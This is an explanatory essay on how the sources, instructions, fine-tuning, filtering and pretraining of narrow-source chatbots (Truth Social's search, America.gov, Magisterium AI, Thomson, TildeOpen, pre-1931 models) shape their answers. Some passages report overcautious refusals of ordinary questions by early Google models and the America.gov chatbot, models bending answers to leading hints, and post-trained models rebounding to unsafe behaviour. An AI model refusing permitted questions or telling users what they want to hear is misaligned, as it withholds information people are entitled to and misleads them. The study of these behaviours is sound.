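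Trump Media uses Perplexity's system through an API, which lets one company's software call on another's. API customers can restrict which websites the search covers. For the Washington Post article *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, Harwell (2025) asked Perplexity whether Truth Social had set such a restriction. A spokesman first said that it had, then said only that it probably had, because Perplexity can't see what customers do with the API. The launch announcement didn't mention a restriction, so the evidence for a list of permitted sites comes mainly from the links in the chatbot's answers.

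Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* compares answers from Truth Search AI and the free public version of Perplexity to the same seven questions, asked at about the same time. The questions included why Trump was impeached, whether he lost the 2020 election and whether the new *Naked Gun* film was good. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven Truth Search answers. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times, which are also conservative outlets. Public Perplexity cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. The two versions had no sources in common, yet most of their answers were similar.

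Harwell took several questions from Trump's posts. When asked whether crime in Washington was "totally out of control", the tool said it wasn't and mentioned federal reports of large declines in violent crime through 2024. It found no evidence that tariffs were lifting the stock market, and it called Trump's claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election "baseless", but it agreed with him that AI is one of the most important technological revolutions in history. The Daily Beast reported that the tool also denied that inflation under Joe Biden had been the highest in American history.

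In November 2025 The Bulwark, a news site critical of Trump, asked the tool five more questions. Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs* printed them with the answers. The tool said that Americans bear most of the cost of tariffs and that Trump had not formally ended any war since returning to office. Some questions hinted at the answer. One asked whether Trump had lied about the 2020 election, and the tool replied "Yes". Gupta and colleagues found that post-trained models tend to accept such hints. But hints can't explain all the results, because the tool also answered no when asked whether grocery prices had gone down, and it rejected the wording that Harwell took from Trump.

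### Why the answers contradicted Trump

One explanation is that the model's training influenced the answers more than the list of sources did. Perplexity's system relies on a model that presumably learned from a broad sample of the web, including years of coverage of the 2020 election. The other explanation is that the listed outlets report the same facts as other outlets. Fox News has commentators who defend Trump, but it also reports election results, court rulings and federal statistics.

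One of Harwell's examples supports the second explanation. When he asked the tool to name the best president, it answered that Barack Obama had the highest favourability among living presidents and cited a Fox News article about polls. The tool could give that answer by searching for and finding the article, without any outside knowledge.

The wording of other answers fits the first explanation somewhat better. The tool called the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021 an "insurrection", a word that many conservative writers avoid, but a Fox News report could contain it in a quotation. The Bulwark's question about the attack gave the year as 2020, and the answer used the correct year. That date could have come from the model's training data or from almost any source article on the subject.

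An easy first check would be to see whether the linked articles support the answers. Neither Axios nor Harwell reports doing this systematically. The Axios comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict similar answers from different outlets.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran a more controlled test with 705 US adults. They built two fact-checking chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. Each chatbot also had instructions to express the matching ideology. The users then asked them about political headlines, half of them false:

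| Chatbot | False headlines judged correctly | True headlines judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 90–91% | 88–91% |
| Right-leaning | 85–91% | 80–86% |

The ranges cover two studies. A partisan list combined with partisan instructions made only a modest difference to the verdicts, much as at Truth Social. However, the instructions also told both chatbots to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes where possible, and the researchers had taken the false headlines from fact-checking sites, so a chatbot could sometimes find the article that had debunked the headline. The researchers credit this arrangement for much of the accuracy. They changed the outlets and the instructions together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

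When a chatbot wrongly rejected a true headline, users' trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, and a correct verdict raised it by about the same amount.

A true-or-false verdict is also a crude measure of slant. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) notes that an answer can consist entirely of supported facts and still amplify one side's framing, because the model has to condense many retrieved facts into a few. Truth Search AI could therefore report the election result correctly and still be slanted by what it leaves out. When the news site 404 Media asked it whether Trump was in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the tool quickly dismissed the idea that he was criminally implicated, according to *Truth Social’s new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News*. Judging whether that reply was slanted would require knowing what else the search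 had found.

How well a list limits a model's sources also depends on how the maker applies it. Perplexity's feature restricts the search itself, so pages from other sites shouldn't reach the model. A maker who only tells a model which outlets to use has less control. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models that were asked to use ten selected news sources. ChatGPT's answers fell outside the list 24.9% of the time, Claude's 62.5% and Gemini's 99.4%, though these counts seem to include answers that named no source. When the models kept to the list, they cited the New York Times and CNN far more than Fox News. These are older models, but the result shows that a model's training can influence which sources it cites as well as what it writes.

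### Separating the list from the weights

For Truth Search AI, a comparison that separates the list, the instructions and the weights would have four steps:

1. Collect questions about Trump's claims, including some on which conservative and other outlets report different things.
2. For each question, save one set of passages from the listed outlets and one from a mixed group. Using the same saved passages every time removes the effect of the search.
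3. Give each set to two different general models, once with the product's instructions and once with neutral ones. This makes eight set-ups.
4. Run each set-up many times, and have graders who don't know which one they are reading record whether the answer contradicts Trump.

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* uses part of this design. It fixed retrieval at one article per political stance, then traced each fact in an answer to the article it came from.

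With the instructions held constant, let s(mixed, A) be the share of answers that contradict Trump when model A reads the mixed passages, and name the other shares in the same way. The average effect of the list is

½ · [s(mixed, A) − s(listed, A) + s(mixed, B) − s(listed, B)]

and the average effect of replacing model A with model B is

½ · [s(mixed, A) − s(mixed, B) + s(listed, A) − s(listed, B)]

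Suppose that model A contradicts Trump in 90% of answers when given passages from mixed sources and 80% when given passages from the listed sources, and that model B does so in 60% and 50%. The list then lowers the rate by 10 percentage points for either model, while the choice of model changes it by 30. Now suppose that model B contradicts him in only 20% of answers with the listed sources. The list's average effect rises to 25 points, but it shifts A by 10 points and B by 40, so how much of the slant is due to the list depends on which model the product uses.

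Pro-Trump passages from the listed outlets, such as an opinion column arguing that the 2020 election was stolen, would be the most useful for choosing between the two explanations for Truth Search AI. If the tool still answered that Biden won when given such a passage, the model's weights or instructions would be overriding the source. If its answer changed, the tool would be following its sources, and its earlier contradictions of Trump probably came from news reports in those sources. Earlier research doesn't give a clear prediction. Recent models in Jeripity Venkata's study nearly always followed a single contradicting sentence, but the models in ClashEval resisted implausible claims, and the claim that the election was stolen is implausible because the result is so well documented.

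An outsider who pays for Perplexity's API could set up a similar list and run part of this comparison, but only Trump Media knows which websites and instructions it uses.

### When the answers change within hours

The chatbot on the US government's website America.gov offers a rough test of how instructions affect answers, because its answers changed too fast for retraining to be a likely cause. The site opened with the chatbot, which runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, on September 29, 2026. The chatbot answers from about 29,000 government websites, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

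Like Truth Search AI, the America.gov chatbot contradicted Trump at first. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that the chatbot found no sign in official sources that fraud had changed the 2020 result. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began to refuse "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached him.

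The refusals soon spread beyond elections. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, recorded that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices with federal statistics on the first morning. It refused the same question that afternoon but was answering similar questions again by evening. The next day, Axios reporters got refusals in some places and answers in others. One refusal read, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results."

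According to the headline on Weissert's report, the White House made the chatbot stop answering. The timing makes a new instruction or filter the most likely cause, but experts interviewed for *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) named other possibilities. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, said that a borderline question might get an answer or a refusal by chance, and that Gemini and Grok might handle it differently. The site may also reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, said that chance might be the cause, but that the chatbot's rules could also be steering it towards what the president or his party wants. Nobody outside the government could tell which explanation was right, because the site's instructions are not public.

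### Magisterium AI and its changes of model

Magisterium AI has kept the same purpose while its maker has changed the underlying general model several times. Longbeard, a company founded by Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched it in July 2023 to answer questions about Catholic teaching. (The magisterium is the church's teaching authority.) The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) described it as a language model whose only sources were some 27,000 church documents. That may fairly describe the library the product searches, but it is wrong about the language model, which another company had trained on far more text.

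In *What is Catholic AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sanders described a system that combines retrieval with prepared instructions and tools. One tool looks up the day's Bible readings, which a model can't work out from its weights. The library began with about 600 official documents, such as the Catechism and the Code of Canon Law, but these weren't enough because users described their personal situations and asked what the church would say to them.

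Longbeard responded by adding homilies and public addresses in which popes applied doctrine to everyday life. Sanders said these made "a huge difference". This is a sensible way to reduce the model's reliance on outside knowledge, since it can take practical advice from a pope's sermon instead of composing it from its weights. The library had grown to more than 28,000 documents by the time of the interview.

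Sanders started with OpenAI's models and also tried an early Google model, apparently PaLM. He called Google's early models "unbelievably woke" and dropped them because they refused to answer some questions about church teaching. The product later ran on Anthropic's Claude and then on Google's newer Gemini models, which did well on the tests he cared about, such as those for hallucination. By the time of the interview, it used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that he called "OSS", presumably OpenAI's gpt-oss.

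The early refusals are evidence about post-training more than about the corpus. Google's corpus almost certainly included a great deal of Catholic writing, along with criticism of it. A corpus hostile to church teaching would probably have produced hostile or mistaken answers. Refusals usually come from post-training or a separate filter. The library is an unlikely cause, since church documents would not lead a model to decline a question about church teaching.

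This evidence is limited because Sanders did not list the refused questions or say how often the refusals occurred, and because Google changed both the corpus and the post-training between PaLM and the Gemini models that he later accepted. A maker also notices refusals more easily than a slight change of emphasis, so a model that answered every question with a mild lean could have passed his tests if they didn't measure that lean.

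Sanders doesn't think a good library is enough. He told the podcast that there was "no way to truly achieve alignment" with another company's pretrained model. He worries, among other things, that such models try to work out a user's values and what the user wants to hear. He has given up on fine-tuning and is training his own model, Ephrem.

Users would have struggled to notice any of these changes. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host and an experienced AI observer, had tried Magisterium AI before the interview and guessed that it ran on GPT-5.

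### Three hard questions about doctrine

In January 2025, Ang asked Magisterium AI three questions on which Catholic sources seem to conflict (*Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, 2025). Ang, who works at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Truthly, a Catholic app with a chatbot.

The first question was how Pope Francis could call all religions paths to God when earlier documents teach that the one true religion subsists in the Catholic Church. The second was how the church's present rejection of the death penalty fits with Thomas Aquinas's defence of it. Ang preferred Magisterium AI's answer to the first question. He found its answer to the second better organised, but rated the content of ChatGPT's and Truthly's answers as comparable. All three explained the change in teaching as a development of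 doctrine. A general model can evidently produce that explanation without Longbeard's library, so the fact that Magisterium AI's answer agrees with church teaching doesn't show that the library produced it.

Gemini refused the two questions that quoted Pope Francis, who was then alive, but answered the third, which named only medieval popes. It may therefore have been following a rule about living public figures rather than one about religion, though Ang didn't test this.

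The third question asked who holds the power to ordain. Under Canon 1012 of the Code of Canon Law, a bishop ordains, but three medieval popes allowed certain abbots, who were only priests, to do so. Ang described the canon and the papal grants in his question. Magisterium AI answered that bishops ordain as a rule, but that popes had made exceptions that met the needs of monastic communities when no bishop was directly involved.

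Ang found this explanation plausible but noted that the answer gave no source for it. The answer cited only the Code of Canon Law, which he had already quoted in the question, so the citation isn't evidence that the search contributed anything.

The explanation about monasteries may well have come from outside Longbeard's library. Gemini, which didn't have that library, also mentioned the needs of religious orders and the difficulty of reaching a bishop. But Magisterium AI may have retrieved a document with this explanation and failed to cite it. Longbeard could find out by checking which passages the model received.

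Outside knowledge did not make this answer worse than those from rival products. ChatGPT's answer was that ordinations by such abbots would be invalid, but Ang points out that the church has never declared the ordinations under these grants invalid. He concluded that Magisterium AI needed a larger library. His study is one theologian's careful reading of a few answers. He knew which product had produced each one, and Longbeard had given him confidential documents. The study can't show how often Magisterium AI goes beyond its sources.

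### A slant that came from the library

A larger library can cause a different problem. A columnist for the National Catholic Reporter asked Magisterium AI three times what the Catholic Church teaches about women deacons. The reply stated that the church "definitively teaches" that it cannot ordain women as deacons, and that it had never sacramentally ordained any. The columnist wrote that the first claim is wrong because the church is still discussing the question, and that the second contradicts the historical evidence.

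The reply also stated that deacons, like priests and bishops, represent Christ as head of the church. The columnist objected that the church describes deacons as representing Christ the servant. The difference matters because a common argument against ordaining women as priests is that a priest stands in the place of Christ the head, and the same argument would apply to ordaining women as deacons if deacons also stood in that place.

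The answer cited two recent articles from a conservative academic journal for its account of deacons. Longbeard had included scholarly articles in the library alongside official documents, and the product presented the opinion in these articles as church teaching. Hagar and colleagues saw the same kind of error in their newsroom test, when a tool reported a senator's opinion as fact.

The citations alone don't prove that the claim came from these articles, but the library is a more likely source than the pretraining corpus. A general model has presumably seen a lot of news coverage of recent popes and synods, which mostly treats the ordination of women deacons as an open question, so a model that relied on its weights would probably have mentioned the debate. Longbeard's instructions could also have contributed to the reply's certainty, for example if they tell the model to state church teaching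 plainly.

The column takes a clear side in the dispute and examines one topic in detail. It reports that the product gave "unvarnished Catholic teaching" on Covid vaccines and homosexuality, so the problem doesn't affect every subject. It also describes the library as out of date, because the product seemed to have no record that the Greek Orthodox Church had ordained a deaconess in Zimbabwe in May 2024.

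A more neutral general model would not correct this kind of slant, and one that followed the journal articles more closely could make it worse. Longbeard could remove the articles, but then the model would have fewer sources for questions that official documents don't settle, and might answer them from its general training. Longbeard could instead label each passage with its author and level of authority, and instruct the model to attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

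## Changing the model itself

Removing an article from a library or rewriting an instruction doesn't change the general model's weights. To change them, a maker can fine-tune the model on the named source, try to make it unlearn something, filter its corpus before pretraining, or train a new model from scratch on chosen text. Fine-tuning and unlearning start from a finished model that anyone can download. Filtering and training from scratch require a new pretraining run, which usually costs far more but gives the maker control over the corpus.

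### Fine-tuning on the named source

Fine-tuning on a scripture can simply continue the next-word training of the pretraining stage, with the scripture as the only text. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and Δ for everything that fine-tuning adds to them, the new weights are

θ = θ₀ + Δ

This training rewards the model for predicting the scripture better, not for losing what it learned about football or tax law, so most outside knowledge remains. Any losses are side effects of changes that help with the scripture. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting.

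*How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites 2024 research which found that fine-tuning a model on a specialised subject mainly damages its ability to follow instructions, and does so before it damages the model's knowledge. Narrow-source products depend on instructions such as "use only these passages". A fine-tuned model could keep its outside knowledge but become less likely to follow an instruction not to use it.

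Sanders, the founder of Magisterium AI, told The Cognitive Revolution that fine-tuning had "literally cut it off at the knees". He thought fine-tuning could give a model the right personality, but said that in his field it did not work well across the "long tail" of unusual questions. He gave no test results and did not describe the method, so the problem may be specific to how Longbeard did the fine-tuning.

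*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) examined how firmly such training takes hold. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on example answers and saved copies along the way. They then trained an earlier copy towards a later copy's answers, and the later copy back towards the earlier one's. Training back produced the lower training loss, or average penalty, for every model and dataset they tried, an effect they call resistance. They also found that a post-trained model returned quickly towards its pretrained behaviour when they fine-tuned it in the opposite direction, for example on unsafe answers after safe ones. They call this rebound.

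*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes both effects to the amount of text at each stage. A Bible has roughly a million tokens, while a modern pretraining corpus has trillions. The paper also describes models that, after more training on good answers, performed better at first but deteriorated faster when researchers fine-tuned them on bad ones.

The order of training matters as well as the amount of text. In the Llama 2 experiment, the model learned last from a few thousand state media documents, and they changed most of its answers. A small dataset used late in training can evidently change what a model usually says while leaving its older tendencies easy to bring back. The cross-tuning experiment also suggests this, because the models' biases mostly followed their pretraining even after a swap of instruction data.

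A fine-tuned product's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can revert towards the general model's behaviour only when the maker trains it again, perhaps to add a new translation or a friendlier manner. The rebound tests covered behaviour such as safety, not religious doctrine, so they don't show how much a fine-tuned scripture model would revert.

### What Thomson kept from Qwen

Thomson Reuters went well beyond ordinary fine-tuning with Thomson, a model that began running some features of its legal assistant CoCounsel in August 2026. Kardos-Nyheim, a senior director in the company's Foundational Research team, says the company started from Snowdon, a model from Imperial College London. *Thomson*, the technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, explains that Snowdon is itself an altered version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The large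 Thomson model derives from Qwen3.5-397B and the small one from Qwen3.6-35B.

The technical report lists control over data as an aim and calls it fully achievable for private data. For the underlying general model, it lists "No control over data used to train open-weight model." Alibaba had also post-trained Qwen before Thomson Reuters started work, so Thomson Reuters inherited the results of both pretraining and post-training.

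The large model went through four steps:

1. Researchers changed the values that Qwen expressed on contested topics, which produced Snowdon.
2. They continued its next-word training on 200 billion tokens, selected from more than 19 trillion. About a third came from the company's own and other curated documents, a third from rewritten versions of such documents, and a third from general text meant to preserve existing abilities.
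3. They merged the resulting weights with the weights from before step 2.
4. They applied preference training and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from scores. Some of the scores depended on accurate citations.

Merging takes a weighted average of two versions of the same model. With θ₀ for the weights before step 2, θ₁ for those after it, and α for the share given to the new version,

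θ_merged = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Chen and colleagues found this necessary because step 2 had damaged abilities from earlier post-training. They also tried gentler training, with smaller or fewer changes to the weights. This did less damage, but the model learned correspondingly less about law, and after post-training it was no better than a model that had skipped step 2. Intensive training followed by a cautious merge did best. The merge restores lost abilities by moving the weights back towards the old ones, so it probably also restores some outside knowledge.

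The scores for the large models show the gains and losses:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks (average) | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial safety tests | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Chen and colleagues say that only coding showed mild forgetting, but factuality also fell by 2.5 points. The factuality score combines a test of recalled facts with a test of keeping to a supplied text, so the drop could come from either or both.

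Much of Thomson's skill came from Qwen. On a legal research test in which every model had the same tools, Qwen scored 87.3 and Thomson 88.9. Kardos-Nyheim reports a larger advantage over other companies' models. When Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law, the cited source supported 83% of its claims, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading models that searched the open web. But Thomson had better sources to search, and the percentages measure whether the cited source supports a claim, not where the model got the claim.

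The large model's final training run cost under $450,000, and development as a whole about $40 million. Thomson Reuters has so far used less than 10% of its content in continued pretraining, so later versions may move further from Qwen. Chen and colleagues argue that the original model will matter little after a few generations. They haven't tested this, and each generation would start with weights from the previous one.

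### Making a model unlearn

Unlearning tries to remove something specific from a finished model. The simplest method uses two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep. Training then lowers the average penalty on the text to keep, L_keep, while raising it on the text to forget, L_forget. With a number γ that sets how hard to push, it minimises

L_keep − γ · L_forget

Unlearning can target a single book or a list of private addresses. It suits a narrow-source product poorly, because outside knowledge includes nearly everything the model has learned, and no one could list it all. Removing even a narrow piece of knowledge can cause problems. A Lutheran chatbot might do better if its model forgot the Presbyterian numbering, in which the ban on killing is the sixth commandment, but then it couldn't explain to a Presbyterian visitor why the numbers differ.

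Historians have a similar problem when they want a model that reasons like someone in 1913. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that modern models "cannot forget" later events and that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. They concede that fine-tuning can change a model, but chose to train new ones on old text.

The rebound effect is another reason for caution. If a little training in the opposite direction can bring back unsafe behaviour, it may also bring back facts that seem to have been removed from a model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* tested changes in behaviour, not the removal of facts, so this is only an inference.

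The first step in making Thomson was a related kind of removal. The researchers wanted to stop Qwen from answering politically sensitive questions in a slanted way. They gave it one set of prompts that produced this behaviour and another that didn't, and recorded its activations just before it began each answer. Subtracting the average for the neutral prompts from the average for the sensitive ones gives a direction, v, that separates the two. They then altered selected parts of the model so that their output along v shrank. If W is the table of weights in one such part and ΔW the change to it, the edit satisfies

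v · (W + ΔW) = (1 − λ) · (v · W)

With λ = 1, the part no longer contributes anything along v. Many edits satisfy this equation, and the researchers chose the one they estimated would disturb the model's other predictions least. For the same reduction in slanted answers, their edits changed other behaviour 51% to 80% less than the standard method did. They then did a round of preference training, with preferred answers based on a public set of principles called the Public AI Constitution.

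The edited models gained about 75 points out of 100 on a test about contested geopolitical topics, while their general ability changed by at most a point. They refused unsafe requests only 0.8 percentage points less often. But on the adversarial safety tests in the table, the large model's score fell from 95.9 to 78.8, although later training recovered most of the loss. The two safety results come from different tests, and the researchers ran the refusal test with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off.

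This edit changes how the model responds to a type of question. It doesn't remove the facts and phrases the model learned from articles about Taiwan or Tibet. The direction also depends on the prompts the researchers chose, so a slant on a subject they didn't think of could remain.

### Filtering before pretraining

Filtering unwanted text out of the training data avoids having to remove knowledge later. TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde, is an unusually well-documented case. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers removed Russian state propaganda from the model's training corpus.

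The researchers began with lists of banned websites and applied them to every language. The lists included outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 sites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Investigators cited in the paper counted over 3.6 million articles from this network in 2024 and concluded that its main aim was to get into language models' training data.

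The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the team also filtered it by topic. Software sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they contained, and the team deleted every cluster with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues justify treating Russian more strictly by citing Russian law. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, so most Russian web pages on the subject give the official view. Deleting whole topics also removes the text where propaganda is likely to be most concentrated. Waight and colleagues found this pattern in Chinese text, where documents about political leaders or institutions matched state media far more often than other documents.

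A topic filter can't distinguish propaganda from dissent. It deletes an exile's essay against the war along with a ministry's press release, and it keeps propaganda in an article about cooking or football. The team acknowledges that TildeOpen may have lost cultural and social detail. In the Llama 2 experiment, training on Chinese text shifted answers in other languages. The reverse could happen if TildeOpen fills the gap by answering Russian questions about the war with what it learned from Polish or Latvian text.

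Nobody has shown how well the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test the model for political bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. A proper test would compare TildeOpen with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text. Training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, which explains why they didn't train a second model.

Filtering training data also affects only the model's weights. A product built on TildeOpen would still process propaganda if its search returned some, and its maker could add propaganda to the weights by fine-tuning.

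### How much text a new model needs

Training from scratch is the only method that could make the claim "trained only on the source" true. The obstacle is the amount of text. A rule that researchers published in 2022 recommends about 20 tokens of training text for each weight in the model. If D is the number of tokens, the recommended number of weights is

N = D / 20

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, applied this rule when planning a set of models for 19th-century Polish. The best annotated collection from the period has about a million words, enough for a model of only about 100,000 weights. Kocur therefore assembled a much larger collection of scanned periodicals and books. The same arithmetic gives very different sizes for other texts:

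| Text | Tokens | Recommended weights |
|---|---|---|
| One Bible | about 1 million | 50,000 |
| Kocur's Polish collection | 6.7 billion | about 340 million |
| Text for a 3-billion-weight model | 60 billion | 3 billion |
| TildeOpen's training text, with repeats | 2 trillion | 100 billion |

A model with 50,000 weights might learn to produce biblical-looking text, but it couldn't answer a question about it. It would be about 2,200 times smaller than the smaller version of BERT, which can't hold a conversation either.

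The rule gives the model size that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing, but developers can depart from it. They often use more text than the recommended amount, as with TildeOpen, which has 30 billion weights rather than 100 billion. They can also use less. A billion-weight model trained on one Bible would mostly memorise it, which might help with quotation but not with explanation.

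Repeating the training text helps to some extent. Kocur's largest model, with 349 million weights, went through its text twice, but adding weights improved the models about twice as much as the second pass did. TildeOpen's makers repeated text in their smaller languages up to 2.5 times and stopped there partly because the risk of memorisation rises after three or four repetitions.

### Why Ephrem needed outside text

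Longbeard's own model, Ephrem, had 3 billion weights in the version that Sanders described to The Cognitive Revolution. By the 2022 rule, it needs 60 billion tokens, or about 60,000 Bibles. Magisterium AI's library had just over 28,000 documents at the time, so the documents would have to average more than 2 million tokens, about twice the length of a Bible. Sanders said some documents are as long as several books, but many others are homilies and short addresses. If the average were 20,000 tokens, the library would provide about 560 million, or less than 1% of the 60 billion needed.

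Sanders gave two reasons for adding text from outside the Catholic collection. The model has to understand many languages, because Magisterium AI has users in 165 countries, and it has to reason about situations that church documents don't mention. He said both abilities take large amounts of data. Newer techniques had helped his team cut the text needed for reasoning, but languages remained difficult. A model learns Korean from Korean text, and a library of church documents may not contain enough of it.

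The outside text also adds outside knowledge to the model. Longbeard tried to deal with this in post-training by teaching the model to take its answers from the weights that hold Catholic knowledge and to use the others only for tasks such as understanding Korean. Sanders called this "a messy process". Ordinary training doesn't sort weights by subject, and the model uses many of the same weights for different texts, so a Korean news article can affect both its Korean and what it says about the church.

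Sanders said that Ephrem's second version scored 50% better than the next best comparable model on Longbeard's own tests of fidelity to church teaching. He did not name the other models or describe the tests. A fidelity score also can't show whether the model used outside knowledge in its answers.

Ephrem was not yet in public use when Sanders gave the interview, and he hoped to finish training a third version by the end of that year. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (June 2026) reported that he had announced a launch in 2027. The article describes Ephrem as a personal spiritual companion that suggests prayers, readings and saints. A companion would need even more knowledge of ordinary life than a research tool does.

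### Models that stop at a given year

Researchers have trained several models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. These models are useful for judging narrow-source products because their makers state exactly what information the model shouldn't contain. If a model trained on text from before 1913 describes the Second World War, later information has leaked into it.

TimeCapsuleLLM is trained only on London texts from 1800 to 1875, and its largest version has 1.2 billion weights. Ranke-4B, by Göttlich and colleagues, is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, each with 4 billion weights and 80 billion tokens of training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and 54 billion tokens of training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with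 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Ranke-4B and talkie both have 20 training tokens per weight. TypewriterLM has about 19, because its training went over the text more than twice.

To measure how much training only on old text hurts performance, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the download page for talkie, the second model has the same design and used the same amount of computing. The two did similarly well on basic language and number tasks, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall performance gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and the subjects covered in old publications account for the rest.

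Scan quality would matter to Longbeard too, since it is digitising old church libraries. In tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised their efficiency to about 70%.

An old corpus also has its own slant. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce prejudice from the period, including antisemitic statements. If a church or law firm trained a model on its own archive, the model would avoid the slant of the modern web but inherit any slant in the archive.

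### Did modern knowledge get in?

Luo and colleagues tested five historical models on 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. Besides TypewriterLM, talkie and TimeCapsuleLLM, they included GPT-1900, trained on text up to 1900, and Mr. Chatterbox, trained on Victorian texts. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it took place. A modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information beyond the description in the question:

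| Model (chat version where available) | Cutoff | Knew events before cutoff | Knew events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column suggests that filtering by date works well but not perfectly. TimeCapsuleLLM's zero is weak evidence of this, because the model can't recall events from before its cutoff either. Under a stricter standard that also required the right year, even talkie recalled only 34.5% of events from before its cutoff and none from after it.

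That strict zero doesn't mean talkie is free of leaks, because a list of short questions can evidently miss them. When Levine and colleagues asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a program that looked for phrases from after 1930, but it missed some.

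Some of these leaks come from misdated text. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes in their largest collection of books. The library catalogue sometimes dates a journal by the year its series began, so a volume from the 1960s can have a catalogue date before 1913.

Ranke-4B's developers try to reduce the risk of later text slipping into the training data. In a forum exchange, the developer explained that the team drops documents from sources with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). The team also checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and not from after it.

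Kocur's audit shows that it is hard to find misdated text by searching for modern words. "Stalin" was a surname in the Polish press of 1914, and the phrase that later became the communist state's name appeared in political agitation of 1905 to 1907. Scanning software had also misread 1289 as 1989 in an old encyclopedia. Kocur found 13 scans from collections of modern editions, and checking catalogue dates had caught none of them.

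After all this checking, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish corpus was still later text from one source, a library of literary works. The lower figure counts only documents that are certainly later, such as a 1930s translation of Proust. Even the lower figure comes to more than a million words, because the corpus contains 3.1 billion.

Kocur tested the finished models by measuring how many bits they needed to predict words from different periods. Each extra bit halves the probability the model gave the text. The largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte (roughly one letter) for vocabulary from after 1918 than for vocabulary from the period, so it gave each byte of the newer words less than an eighth of the probability. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. This is good evidence that the largest model rarely saw the newer words, though its training data could still contain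 modern facts expressed in older words.

Scanning can introduce modern text even when the original documents date from the right period. TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", a notice that Google adds to its scans. More seriously, Levine and colleagues found that new scanning systems based on language models sometimes insert modern facts into the text of old pages. A maker who digitises a scripture or an archive with such a system could therefore add outside knowledge to the named source.

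Post-training can also introduce modern influences, because the example answers usually come from modern people or models. Levine and colleagues say they made talkie conversational without modern chat transcripts or instruction data. That description fits their first round of fine-tuning, which used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But in the next round, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers, and the last round used artificial conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model shapes talkie's behaviour, and report that an earlier, smaller version spoke in listicles after this training.

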